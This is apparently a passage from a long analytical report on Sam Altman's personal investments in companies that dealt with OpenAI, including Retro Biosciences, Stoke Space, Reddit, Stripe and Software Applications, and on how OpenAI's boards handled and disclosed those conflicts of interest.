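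The headline figure, a more than 50-fold increase in the markers of reprogramming, is harder to interpret because almost any increase looks large when the baseline is close to zero. After ten days, cells treated with the natural proteins showed no detectable levels of two late markers. The percentages are more useful. In cells from three donors over the age of 50, more than 30% began to show key markers within seven days.

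OpenAI also reported that cells treated with the new proteins repaired DNA damage better, which matters more for ageing, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two of the three statistical comparisons OpenAI gave were with cells that had received no reprogramming proteins. The third was with cells that had received the natural ones, and its p-value was 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 4% of the time.

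### What Retro gained and what OpenAI disclosed

Retro got better proteins for one of its main research programmes, using a model that competitors couldn't use because OpenAI did not make GPT-4b micro broadly available. OpenAI has not said whether Retro paid for the help or who owns the rights to the new proteins. If Retro owns them and paid little, OpenAI gave something valuable to a company in which its chief executive had invested $180 million.

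The work with Retro showed OpenAI that its methods work in biology. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a series of models for life scientists, starting with GPT-Rosalind, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). It is unclear how much the Retro work contributed to these models, but a company planning to sell AI to biologists had good reason to try it first with a laboratory that could test hundreds of proteins.

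OpenAI did disclose Altman's interest. As of August 2026, a note at the end of the article read "Sam Altman is an investor in Retro Biosciences", followed by a statement that OpenAI's research team had formed the collaboration. OpenAI disclosed less when it announced the Cerebras contract. Altman is not among the contributors named in the article, so a rule covering only authors' interests would not have required the note. But "an investor" understates his role, because he supplied Retro's founding money, and a reader could easily take it to mean a small holding.

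In the note's second sentence, OpenAI responds to the suspicion that Altman arranged the project. Its answer is plausible, because researchers often find their own partners, but it does not establish who approved the project or whether anyone considered other laboratories. Altman had told the press in 2023 about his investment in Retro, so the researchers could easily have known that the project would please him, even if he never mentioned Retro to them.

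Reuters reported that Altman's stake in Retro was worth $258 million at the end of 2025. If he invested only the original $180 million, he had gained $78 million, or 43%. That is about 9% a year over four years, which is unremarkable for such a risky investment, and no evidence that OpenAI's help made Retro's price jump. But the valuation may be based on a funding round from before the results came out, in which case it could not reflect any effect of that help.

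### Stoke Space

Stoke Space, based in Kent, Washington, is developing Nova, a rocket designed to be fully reusable. Altman approached the company in the summer of 2025, and talks picked up that autumn. Under one proposal, OpenAI would have made a series of investments worth billions of dollars that could eventually have given it control of Stoke, according to Fox Business' *Sam Altman eyes rocket company to take on Elon Musk*.

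The stated aim was to build data centres in space. On a podcast in July 2025, Altman had said he guessed that data centres would cover much of the world over time, unless "maybe we put them in space". GeekWire noted that Musk, Jeff Bezos and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had voiced similar ideas, and that a start-up called Starcloud had already put an Nvidia chip into orbit.

OpenAI could pay another company to launch computers into orbit without buying a rocket company. The best argument for owning one is that SpaceX, the leading launch company, belongs to Musk, who was suing OpenAI and running a competing AI company. But Stoke's rocket, Nova, had not yet flown, so OpenAI would have had to pay for its development before knowing whether orbital data centres made sense.

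When The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks in December 2025, public discussion was mostly about Altman's rivalry with Musk. Four months later the newspaper was the first to report that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, by then the couple's family office. The size of the stake is not public. Stoke had also gone through Y Combinator, which may give Altman a second, indirect interest in it.

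Buying Stoke would have raised the same problem as OpenAI's early idea of buying Cerebras, because OpenAI would have set the price of shares that belonged to its chief executive's family and might have bought those shares itself. Conflict-of-interest rules normally treat a husband's holding like the executive's own.

Some OpenAI directors did not know about the talks and privately doubted the idea of data centres in space, according to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026), which summarises the Journal's article. Altman's family owned part of the company, so these talks differed from the early conversations, most of them fruitless, that a chief executive doesn't have to report to the board. It is unclear from the published accounts whether any director knew about the stake. If none did, Altman skipped the first ordinary safeguard, disclosing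 the stake before talks begin, on a deal worth billions of dollars.

Leaving the talks to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, might not have resolved the conflict of interest. The House Oversight Committee noted in its letter that Brockman owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. If that fund is Hydrazine, Brockman also had a financial interest in Stoke.

The talks ended without a purchase. People close to OpenAI told the Journal that the talks were no longer active, and Stoke declined to comment. GeekWire suggested that one reason may have been Altman's recent order that OpenAI concentrate on improving ChatGPT as competition from Google grew. Discussions about launches, rather than an acquisition, reportedly continued into 2026.

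In February 2026 Altman called data centres in space "ridiculous" at a summit in New Delhi, which surprised some people involved in the negotiations. He may have changed his mind, or meant that the idea made no sense yet. Either way, the remark counts against the theory that he was using the idea to push up the value of Stoke's shares, because he would probably not have mocked the company's most exciting new market in public if that were his aim.

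### What Altman's knowledge is worth to OpenAI

Altman's defenders can reply that OpenAI benefits from a chief executive who knows hundreds of start-ups. He hears about new technology early, he can judge founders he has watched for years, and they take his calls. A rule that barred OpenAI from doing business with any company he had backed would exclude many of the best start-ups.

Merge is the best example for this argument because it might not exist in its present form without Altman, and OpenAI invested at the start. Retro is a weaker example than it looks. If OpenAI's research team formed the collaboration without Altman, as its account implies, OpenAI didn't benefit from his knowledge of Retro. If OpenAI did benefit, he had more influence on the choice than the account suggests.

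Altman also knows most about the companies he has already backed, and people tend to think well of what they have bought. As a director of Merge, he may learn of serious problems there, but his duty to the company could prevent him from telling OpenAI about them. OpenAI would then hear all of his enthusiasm but only some of his doubts.

The argument shows that OpenAI should listen to Altman's suggestions, but not that he or his family should be the ones to profit when OpenAI acts on them. OpenAI could ask for shares in return for its help, as it did with Cerebras. It received shares in Merge but has not said whether it received any in Retro, where Altman has far more at stake.

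## Reddit, Stripe and Software Applications

Altman or his funds held shares in Reddit, Stripe and Software Applications, and OpenAI did business with all three. It licensed Reddit's posts, used Stripe to collect its subscribers' payments, and in 2025 bought Software Applications, a small company that made an assistant for Mac computers. Almost any AI developer might have done business with Reddit or Stripe, and the business reasons for all three deals are fairly easy to see. Altman's part in the deals and how much OpenAI told the public matter more.

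### Altman's history at Reddit

In 2014, Altman helped Reddit raise $50 million and briefly served as its chief executive. He remained on the board until 2022, when he left without much notice, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman owns a big chunk of Reddit*.

In a 2014 blog post quoted by RetailWire, Altman said he and the other investors in a Reddit funding round would give 10% of their new shares to Reddit's users. He also gave Reddit the right to vote his shares from the round, so that investors could not force the company to sell itself, but he could still profit from his investment. In 2021, while he was still on Reddit's board, his fund Apollo Projects and a related vehicle paid about $50 million for more Reddit shares at $42.47 each.

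Robison (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* that Altman and his entities owned 8.7% of Reddit by February 2024, making him its third-largest shareholder. Steve Huffman, Reddit's co-founder and chief executive, owned 3.3%. Altman sold no shares when Reddit went public that March, according to Fortune (2024), though the new shares Reddit issued reduced his percentage. He therefore still held all his shares when Reddit and OpenAI announced their agreement two months later.

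### What OpenAI got from Reddit

OpenAI and Reddit announced the partnership in a joint post on 16 May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI got access to Reddit's data interface, which delivers posts in an organised form as people publish them. This helps a chatbot answer questions about events that happened after its training. Reddit would use OpenAI's models to build features for its users and moderators, and OpenAI would buy advertising on Reddit.

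OpenAI had good reason to want a licensing agreement with Reddit, which holds nearly two decades of people's questions and answers. But only Reddit can license the whole collection, so OpenAI couldn't check the price against rival bids. The best comparison is Google's similar agreement with Reddit, signed that January and worth $60 million according to Fortune (2024).

GeekWire put OpenAI's agreement with Reddit at $200 million. Google's was $60 million, but how the prices compare depends on how long each contract lasts. If Google's covered one year and OpenAI's covered three, OpenAI paid about $67 million a year, slightly more than Google. If OpenAI's covered two years, it paid $100 million a year, two-thirds more than Google. The two licences may also have allowed different uses.

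Altman's testimony that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action makes the comparison harder still. The subject of the dispute isn't in the reported testimony, but the obvious candidate is OpenAI's earlier use of Reddit posts. Reddit has since sued another AI company, Anthropic, for allegedly training on its data without permission, which Anthropic disputes, according to Booth (2025), in *Steve Huffman*. If OpenAI was settling a similar complaint, part of the $200 million may have paid for past use, and Google's price would be a poor guide to what the rest was worth.

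### The $69 million gain

Reddit's shares closed at $56.38 on the day of the announcement, before the news came out, according to Fortune (2024). They closed at $62.04 the next day, as Reddit (2024) stated in a securities filing. Altman and his entities held 12.2 million shares, so the rise of $5.66 a share added about $69 million to the value of their stake.

The $69 million figure may overstate Altman's gain. Reddit's shares had fallen 5.5% in the hours before the announcement, from about $59.66, and measured from that earlier price, the gain was about $29 million. The fall may have had nothing to do with OpenAI, in which case $69 million is the better estimate, but nobody can tell from two days of prices. Altman also didn't own all 12.2 million shares himself. Some belonged to Apollo Projects, which has outside investors.

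Even so, the gain shows that Altman's conflict of interest gave him a much stronger incentive to see a deal signed than to see Reddit get a particularly good price. If OpenAI had paid Reddit an extra $10 million, Altman's side would have owned 7.6% of that, or $760,000. The announcement was worth up to 90 times as much to them, because it raised Reddit's market value by about $900 million, more than four times the reported value of the contract. Investors presumably took the deal as a sign that Reddit could sell its data to other AI companies too.

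The announcement accounted for only a small part of Altman's gains on Reddit. In October 2024 Reddit's shares rose about 40% in a day, to $114, after the company reported its first profit and 100 million daily users. The rise added about $400 million to Altman's stake, which Fortune (2024) then valued at $1.4 billion. Advertising and a fast-growing audience had helped Reddit's results, as had revenue from AI companies.

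Reuters reported that Altman had sold the stake by the end of 2025. The date and price of the sale are unclear. Selling ended the conflict because he no longer gains if OpenAI renews the contract on generous terms. Leaving the boards of Helion and Oklo did not end his conflicts involving those companies.

### Who negotiated the agreement

The 2024 announcement ended with a two-sentence disclosure that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had led the partnership, and that the "independent Board of Directors" had approved it. Altman had rejoined that board two months earlier, but a spokesperson said he had recused himself from the decision, according to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying an American report.

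At the trial in May 2026, Altman described taking part in the Reddit deal, though most readers would have concluded that he had stayed out of it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations with Reddit. Altman answered, "We decided that the board would approve any final terms." He said other people had been in the room with him and called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He also testified that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context.

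The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. "Spearheading" was Molo's word, and Lightcap could have led the deal while Altman joined some of the meetings. The spokesperson spoke only of the decision, and Altman may well have recused himself from it. But the disclosure omitted that Altman, a shareholder, had helped to negotiate the deal, which is what a reader worried about a conflict would most have wanted to know.

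Altman also used "recusal" loosely, since he took part in the negotiation and any colleagues in the room worked for him. The process he described is better called board approval of a deal he helped negotiate.

That arrangement can be lawful. If the directors knew about his shares, asked him to take part anyway and then judged the terms independently, they met most of Delaware law's requirements. The directors' request, if Altman remembers it correctly, is the best point in his favour, because it means the people he was supposed to protect from his conflict had considered and accepted it.

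Their reason for asking him is less convincing. Altman knew Reddit's managers and history far better than Lightcap did, but he could have briefed Lightcap beforehand and stayed out of the mediation. The board's final vote was also a weaker check than usual, because the alternative to this agreement may have been a lawsuit. Directors will usually choose a finished settlement over a court case, so the people in the mediation had already made many of the decisions.

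Altman's "context" may have been partly personal. According to Briefly's *'I really felt in my bones' Reddit shouldn't hand over data*, Alexis Ohanian, who founded Reddit with Huffman, said on a podcast that Altman had asked in 2015 or 2016 "to basically aggressively scrape Reddit", that is, use software to copy its posts in bulk. Ohanian said he opposed the idea, argued about it with Huffman and lost.

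This is one man's recollection of a conversation about ten years earlier. It also describes the reverse conflict, in which OpenAI would have benefited and Reddit's other shareholders would have had reason to complain. Free data for OpenAI would not obviously have made Altman richer, because he had shares in Reddit but none in OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. If the later legal dispute was about that same copying, though, Altman was a witness to what Reddit had allowed. That would explain why the directors wanted his help, but it would also have been a reason to let somebody else negotiate, since he might have preferred a quiet settlement to questions about his own part.

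A report carried by Connecticut Public (2026) grouped Reddit with the "circular" deals common in Silicon Valley, in which an investor gives a company money and the company spends it on the investor's products. It noted that Musk makes such deals too, which is a fair reply to any suggestion that Altman's business methods are unique. But the description doesn't fit Reddit very well, because OpenAI was not an investor in Reddit. The two companies agreed to buy things from each other, and the complaint was about Altman's interest in both.

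### Stripe

Stripe makes software that lets businesses take payments online. Altman invested early, and his stake was worth $633 million at the end of 2025, more than any other holding listed in the trial exhibit except Helion. Investors valued Stripe at $65 billion in 2024, according to Quartz. If it was worth at least that much when his shares were valued, he owned less than 1% of it.

OpenAI and Stripe announced a partnership in March 2023, a month after OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus, its subscription for individuals. Stripe would collect the payments and use GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, in its own products, starting with a tool that answered programmers' questions about its documentation. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, said Stripe was also helping with recurring bills, tax compliance and financial operations, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI teams up with Stripe to monetise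 ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had set up a worldwide payment system for several products within weeks.

That speed is a good reason to choose Stripe, an obvious supplier for a company with a suddenly popular product that doesn't want to spend a year building its own billing system. Stripe says that every company on the Forbes list of 50 leading AI start-ups that takes online payments uses its service. Stripe has an interest in making this claim, but it is easy to check and would be embarrassing if false. The chief executives of those companies mostly had no stake in Stripe, so Altman's shares are not needed to explain why OpenAI chose it.

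Overcharging OpenAI could hardly have made Altman much money either. Suppose OpenAI's customers paid $10 billion a year through Stripe, and Stripe's fee was a tenth of a percentage point too high. OpenAI would lose $10 million a year, and Altman's share of that would be less than $100,000, compared with the $633 million he held in Stripe. Any large gain would have to come from a higher valuation, as it did at Reddit. If the OpenAI contract made investors value Stripe 5% more highly, his stake would rise by about $32 million. But the contract would then have to add more than $3 billion to Stripe's $65 billion valuation, which is a lot to attribute to one customer's billing.

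The companies' later work on shopping could matter more. Sacra's *Stripe powers agentic checkout in ChatGPT* gives 29 September 2025 as the date OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving a conversation with ChatGPT. When a customer paid, Stripe issued a token, a payment credential that worked only for that seller and that total. ChatGPT passed the token to the seller, who could then collect the money without ChatGPT revealing the customer's card number.

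OpenAI and Stripe jointly wrote the rules for these exchanges and published them as an open standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Sacra, which researches private companies, argues that the standard gives Stripe influence over how an AI agent proves whom it is acting for and how sellers get paid. It compares this with the early days of online payments, when companies that controlled such rules gained lasting business. If that is right, helping to write the standard could be worth far more to Stripe than its fees from ChatGPT subscriptions.

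Altman's interest therefore deserved more attention in 2025 than in 2023, because OpenAI was choosing a partner to help design a market and other payment companies would have wanted the role. The main protection is that the standard is open, so sellers can use it with other payment companies. Sacra notes that Microsoft's Copilot assistant also uses it. This limits how much OpenAI could favour Stripe, although a company that helps write a standard usually has its own products ready first.

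Stripe's announcement quoted Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, and did not mention that Altman was a shareholder. At the trial, Musk's lawyers raised the dealings with Stripe along with those with Cerebras and Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. It is unclear who at OpenAI approved them. Given Stripe's popularity and the size of Altman's percentage stake, independent directors would probably have agreed without much debate, and OpenAI could have disclosed their approval in one sentence.

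### Software Applications

OpenAI bought Software Applications in October 2025. The company made Sky, a Mac assistant that floated over the screen, interpreted what was on it and could operate other programs on request. The whole team joined OpenAI, which planned to build these abilities into ChatGPT.

Software Applications had raised $6.5 million from investors including Altman and Dylan Field, the chief executive of the design-software company Figma, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Buys Mac AI Interface Builder Software Applications Incorporated*. The idea of buying Cerebras or Stoke had raised the same conflict, but OpenAI did buy Software Applications.

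OpenAI (2025) disclosed at the end of its announcement that "an investment fund associated with Sam Altman" had held a passive investment in Software Applications. It said that Simo and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had led the purchase and that the board's independent Transaction and Audit Committees had approved it.

This is the fullest disclosure OpenAI has made about a deal with one of Altman's companies. OpenAI said that the interest was held through a fund, that the fund had no role in running Software Applications, which is what "passive" normally means, and which committees had approved the purchase. It had given no such information about its investment in Merge or its research with Retro. The approval by two committees of outside directors mattered most because Simo and Turley both worked under Altman.

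OpenAI didn't disclose the price, the size of the fund's holding or Altman's share of the fund. If the fund had supplied $1 million of the $6.5 million, and that round had bought 20% of the company, the fund would have owned about 3%. It would then have received about $3 million from a $100 million sale. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that Altman's gain was probably small compared with his other holdings. The committees would have needed the real figures, along with evidence of what another buyer would have paid.

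The announcement did not say whether OpenAI paid in cash or shares. Technology companies often buy start-ups partly with their own shares. If OpenAI did so here, a fund connected with Altman could have acquired OpenAI stock, giving him another indirect interest in the company.

OpenAI also didn't state in the disclosure that Altman had stayed out of the negotiation. It said who led the purchase and who approved it, just as it had for Reddit, where Altman turned out to have been present for the talks. No evidence shows that he took part this time, and a passive investor in a small company would have had much less "context" to offer. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by saying he had no part in the talks.

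### Humane, Lattice, Formation Bio and io

The exhibit lists three other companies whose dealings with OpenAI have attracted less attention. Humane made the AI Pin, a wearable assistant that used OpenAI's models. It sold poorly, and HP bought most of the company's assets in 2025 for about half of what investors had put in. Lattice sells software for managing staff, so OpenAI may simply have been a customer, but the published accounts of the trial don't describe their dealings. Formation Bio partnered with OpenAI and the drug company Sanofi in 2024 to develop AI tools for testing new medicines.

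OpenAI also bought io, the hardware start-up of former Apple design head Jony Ive, for $6 billion, according to TechRepublic. If Altman held any stake in io, even 1% would have been worth $60 million at that price. In 2023 he had sought investors for an AI device that was probably an early version of io's project.

No public evidence shows that Altman held shares in io when OpenAI bought it in 2025. The company is not among the nine in the exhibit, and Musk's lawyers are very unlikely to have overlooked a stake in one of OpenAI's largest acquisitions. But the exhibit also left out Rain, so io's absence does not prove that Altman had no stake. A disclosure like the one for Software Applications, stating that neither Altman nor his funds had any interest in io, would settle the question.

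## How OpenAI's boards handled Altman's interests

OpenAI had a written conflict-of-interest policy at least two years before its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but its tax returns describe no system for checking his investments against the company's deals. The directors who took over gave that job to an audit committee in 2024. They have not published the rules the committee applies, so outsiders have to judge the rules by how OpenAI handled particular deals.

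### The rules before the dismissal

OpenAI reported in its Form 990s for 2023 and 2024 that it had a conflict-of-interest policy with yearly disclosure and that it enforced the policy. In the 2023 form, it wrote that its Secretary did this by reminding directors and officers of the policy once a year and answering any questions. OpenAI had used the same sentence in its return for 2021.

A yearly reminder is weak enforcement, because finding a conflict requires someone to compare what an executive owns with the companies his employer is dealing with. The returns don't mention anyone doing this. The Secretary, Chris Clark, also got most of his pay from the business Altman ran, which would have made it awkward for him to question Altman's answers.

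The outside directors had little time to do the work themselves. According to the 2023 return, they spent about three hours a week on OpenAI and received no pay. Three of the nine directors left between February and May 2023, and nobody had replaced them by November. Three of the remaining six, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI.

These directors knew that Altman had a stake in Helion, and some had heard about the planned chip company, but Helen Toner says they did not know that he owned the Startup Fund. Altman says he disclosed his conflicts fully.

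Directors felt uninformed, which is odd if OpenAI required yearly disclosure. Altman's disclosures may have been incomplete, or they may have reached only the Secretary. Even a complete list might not have helped much. It would have had more than 400 companies, most of them irrelevant to OpenAI, and a director would have struggled to pick out the few that mattered without knowing the size of each stake and which companies were in talks with OpenAI.

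### How far investments figured in the dismissal

In its statement of 17 November 2023, the board gave one reason for dismissing Altman: he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The statement did not mention his investments. The causes of the dismissal are still contested three years later, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Altman's investments were probably one cause, but not the main one.

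In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee cited news reports and wrote that the board had asked him to step down because it knew so little about his investments. The Wall Street Journal article it cites makes a weaker claim, that potential conflicts contributed to the dismissal. The Journal reported that some directors felt the lack of disclosure "made it impossible to understand" how Altman might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI.

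Toner's public statements fit the more cautious account. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, picks out three allegations that Toner made in a podcast interview that May. Toner said that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without warning the board, that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes, and that he had not told them he owned the Startup Fund. Only the last concerns his financial interests. OpenAI replied, without addressing the fund, that it was disappointed Toner kept revisiting these issues and that an outside review had not traced Altman's dismissal to concerns about safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors.

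That month, Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, argued in The Economist that his long-standing patterns of behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. Those decisions could include deals with his companies, but they did not single out any such deals.

In a video deposition played at the trial in May 2026, Toner said the reasons for removing Altman included a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight", Local News Matters reported. Her reported examples were mostly about products and safety reviews. She testified, for instance, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Musk's lawyers were attacking Altman's investments at the same trial, so they had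 every reason to bring out anything damaging she knew about those investments.

Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

These accounts suggest that Altman's investments mattered to the directors mainly because they were one more subject on which the directors felt uninformed. The directors might well have dismissed him without that complaint, since they had several others about his candour. But the complaint was serious, because directors who don't know what their chief executive owns can't decide when he should recuse himself.

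### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI announced that an independent committee of the new board would oversee a review of what had happened. The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the committee published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

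According to the summary, which OpenAI posted on its website, WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its "broad discretion". The firm also found that the directors had moved too fast to investigate fully or let Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

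The summary doesn't mention Altman's outside investments. It states that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding" several matters, including OpenAI's finances, but this refers to the company's money, not Altman's. The summary leaves open whether his investments were among the reasons the directors stopped trusting him.

WilmerHale may still have examined the investments. It considered "management and governance issues" that people had raised with the old board, and these could have included conflicts of interest. If it compared Altman's holdings with OpenAI's suppliers and partners, that comparison would be more useful today than anything in the summary, because it would show what the company knew in early 2024, before the agreements with Reddit, Helion and Cerebras.

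The review was also less independent than one by a court or regulator would have been. The committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to a board formed as part of the deal to bring Altman back, and that board would have found it very awkward to conclude that he should go. That does not make the findings wrong, and the review's finding that the old board's statement was accurate makes a whitewash unlikely.

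### The audit committee and the unpublished policy

On the day it announced the findings, the board said it was strengthening the conflict-of-interest policy, setting up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and adding three outside directors. It did not explain how the policy would change. Strengthening it suggests that the directors thought the old policy was too weak, whatever part it had played in the dismissal.

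The return for 2024 gives the best public outline of the new system. Directors and officers must disclose any potential conflict and, once a year, confirm that they are complying with the policy and fill in a disclosure form. OpenAI says the Audit Committee, whose members are all independent directors, oversees this process. The outside directors also had more time for the work, about five hours a week, and OpenAI now paid them.

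This was a clear improvement on the Secretary's reminder, because the committee's members don't work for Altman and can refuse to approve a deal. A disclosure form also records what Altman told the directors and when, which they can check if a dispute arises.

The public, however, can see less than before. In its return for 2021, OpenAI said its governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements were available on request. In its returns for 2023 and 2024, it said it makes no documents public "except as required by law". It had not published the new policy by April 2026 and does not appear to have done so since. The return also describes only the nonprofit's policy, whereas the deals now belong to OpenAI Group PBC, the business the nonprofit controls.

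The policy's wording matters because people use "recusal" to mean different things. At the trial, Altman used the word for an arrangement in which he joined the Reddit talks and the board approved the final terms. If the policy defines recusal that way, he complied with it, and the policy itself is at fault. If it requires a conflicted executive to stay out of negotiations, the board must have made an exception for him, and the committee's minutes should record why.

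Companies often keep internal rules private, and OpenAI has no general duty to publish this policy while its shares are not publicly traded. But it could do so without revealing the price of any deal or the size of any holding.

### Taylor's defence

Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, has defended Altman, saying he "consistently followed policies". Taylor joined the board on 29 November 2023, so for earlier years he has to rely on records and other people's accounts. He is much better placed to judge later events, and some evidence supports him. OpenAI moved the Startup Fund out of Altman's name within weeks of announcing the stronger policy, and later refused to invest in Helion.

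But Taylor's claim is about compliance, so its value depends on what the policies required. Under the old system, an executive could apparently comply by disclosing his interests once a year. Taylor can be right that Altman followed the rules even if they let him negotiate with a company he partly owned.

This defence is harder to make for Stoke Space, the rocket company, because some directors did not know about the talks. Altman met the requirement to disclose any potential conflict if he told the Audit Committee about his family's stake beforehand, but it is hard to see how he followed the policy if he told nobody. OpenAI could settle this by giving the date of the disclosure.

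Taylor himself runs an AI start-up, Sierra. In February 2024 he promised to recuse himself wherever Sierra and OpenAI might overlap (Robison, 2024). That is good practice because it makes the conflict known in advance. Recusal is also much easier for Taylor, a part-time chairman with one company to watch, than for Altman, who runs OpenAI every day and has stakes in hundreds of companies.

### Recusal at each stage of a deal

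Altman testified that he is recused from related-party transactions and lets the boards of the companies involved decide, according to Lopatto and Field. But a board decides near the end of a deal, and a chief executive can influence the result at five stages. Recusal works properly only if he steps back from all of them.

| Stage | What full recusal requires | An example from Altman's deals |
|---|---|---|
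| Idea | He discloses his stake and lets others decide whether to pursue the deal | He proposed Helion to OpenAI's board in 2022 |
| Staff work | People outside his control assess the company and its rivals | Some employees avoided the Slack channel about investing in Helion |
| Negotiation | He stays out of the talks and does not advise either side | He took part in the Reddit talks |
| Approval | Directors without a stake decide, with their own advisers | He did not vote on Helion |
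| Later management | Someone else enforces, extends or ends the contract | OpenAI can more than double its order from Cerebras |

Altman has recused himself most consistently at the approval stage, which is also the easiest stage for him to give up. By then his staff have usually narrowed the choice to one company and one set of terms, so the directors can only accept the deal or throw away months of work.

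At the idea stage, a chief executive's suggestion carries more weight than anyone else's. An engineer who proposes a fusion company has to persuade people that it is worth their time, but if the chief executive proposes one, the staff will probably start work on it, even if he stresses that they can say no. He could reduce this influence by sending such ideas to the Audit Committee first.

Altman's authority does most harm during the staff work on a deal, because directors see only what employees choose to tell them. Suppose, hypothetically, that five employees doubt a deal is sensible and each has a 30% chance of telling a director. The directors will hear at least one warning 83% of the time. If the chief executive's stake makes the employees more cautious and each one's chance falls to 10%, the directors will hear a warning only 41% of the time. Even if nobody threatens the employees,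 a modest reluctance to speak can leave a board with no sign that anything is wrong.

The whistleblower hotline might help a little, because it lets employees raise doubts anonymously. But people mostly use such lines to report misconduct, and doubting that a reactor will work is not an accusation of misconduct. It would be better for the committee to ask each reviewer privately for an opinion.

When OpenAI negotiates with a company Altman has invested in, that company also knows that he gains from every concession OpenAI makes. Reddit's managers had worked with Altman for years and could have phoned him if talks with his deputy had gone badly. Proper recusal would therefore require Altman to refuse such calls, and OpenAI to tell the other company at the start that he will.

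Companies most easily forget the last stage, which is carrying out a signed contract. A contract for power or computing can run for ten years, and during that time someone has to decide whether to excuse a late delivery, pay early or order more. These decisions may never reach the Audit Committee because they don't look like new deals. They matter especially at OpenAI because Altman spends so much of his time securing energy and computing, as GeekWire reported. Excusing one supplier's delay is also a decision about the whole supply plan, which is Altman's job.

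### Two Delaware cases on recusal

The software company Oracle's $9.3 billion purchase of NetSuite in 2016 shows how much the early stages of a deal can matter in court. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder and chairman, owned about 40% of NetSuite. He stepped aside early, and Oracle's board gave a special committee with its own advisers full power over the deal. Shareholders sued anyway. In *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* (2023), Delaware's Court of Chancery found that Ellison had kept out of the process, so he did not have to prove that the price was fair.

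Tesla bought the solar-panel company SolarCity the same year, when Musk was chairman and the largest shareholder of both. He proposed the purchase to Tesla's board several times and talked to its bankers while the deal was under way. In *In re Tesla Motors Stockholder Litigation* (2022), the same court criticised his involvement but ruled that the price was fair. Musk won, but only after years of litigation and an eleven-day trial on the merits of the deal.

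Altman's role in the Reddit agreement looks more like Musk's conduct than Ellison's, although Altman says the board asked him to take part. He also owned far less of Reddit than Musk did of SolarCity. The Tesla ruling partly helps Altman because it shows that a deal can be fair even when the conflicted executive was too involved in it. But to rely on that ruling, OpenAI would need good evidence that the price was fair, and Reddit had no direct competitor whose offer could be used for comparison.

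### Brockman's ties to Altman

When a chief executive steps aside, his deputy normally takes over. At OpenAI that would be Greg Brockman, the president, who has financial ties to Altman. Evidence at the trial showed that Brockman holds stakes in Cerebras and Helion, both of which Altman has backed, and a share of Altman's family office. The share was worth $10 million when the two men arranged it in 2017.

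Brockman's share of Altman's family office is the most awkward of these ties because it covers many companies. He knows he owns part of Helion, so he can stay out of decisions about it, but he would need an up-to-date list of the family office's holdings to know when they give him a conflict. He also gains when Altman's investments do well overall, which makes him a poor judge of whether Altman should have been allowed to make them.

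Unlike Altman, Brockman has a very large direct stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $30 billion according to the Reuters headline cited in the House letter. Fortune (2026) values OpenAI at $852 billion, so he owns about 3.5% of the company. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $100 million, he would lose about $3.5 million on his OpenAI shares. He would gain overall only if he owned more than 3.5% of the supplier, including his part of Altman's holding. Brockman therefore probably has a good reason to bargain hard over an ordinary supply contract.

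That protection is much weaker when a deal raises the supplier's valuation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Brockman owned 0.5% of Helion. If OpenAI had invested at the proposed $35 billion valuation, his shares would have risen on paper from $27 million to $175 million. If Helion's later valuation was right, OpenAI would have overpaid by about $270 million, but his share of that loss would have been less than $10 million. He would have had a strong reason to favour the investment despite his large stake in OpenAI.

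There is no evidence that Brockman pushed for any of these deals, and he did not vote on Helion.

OpenAI's tax returns don't disclose the family-office arrangement. Nonprofits must state on Form 990 whether any director or officer had a business relationship with another, and OpenAI answered "No" for both 2023 and 2024. That may well be correct, because the IRS defines "business relationship" narrowly. Investing in the same entity counts only if each person is a director or officer of it or owns more than 10%, and payments between the two people count only if made that year. The directors needed to consider more broadly whether Brockman would be free to disagree with Altman about Altman's own companies.

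### Who could act in Altman's place

OpenAI has had other executives lead several of these deals. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, led the Reddit partnership, and Fidji Simo and Nick Turley led the purchase of Software Applications. None of the three is known to have had a stake in the company involved. Executives who own OpenAI shares also lose money if OpenAI overpays.

But all three worked under Altman. Simo had previously overseen him as one of the three new outside directors who joined the board in March 2024. By 2025 she was running a large part of OpenAI's business under him. She may have been fully independent while she was a director. But if directors can hope for a senior job at the company, a cautious board will ask whether they have discussed one before it counts their votes as independent.

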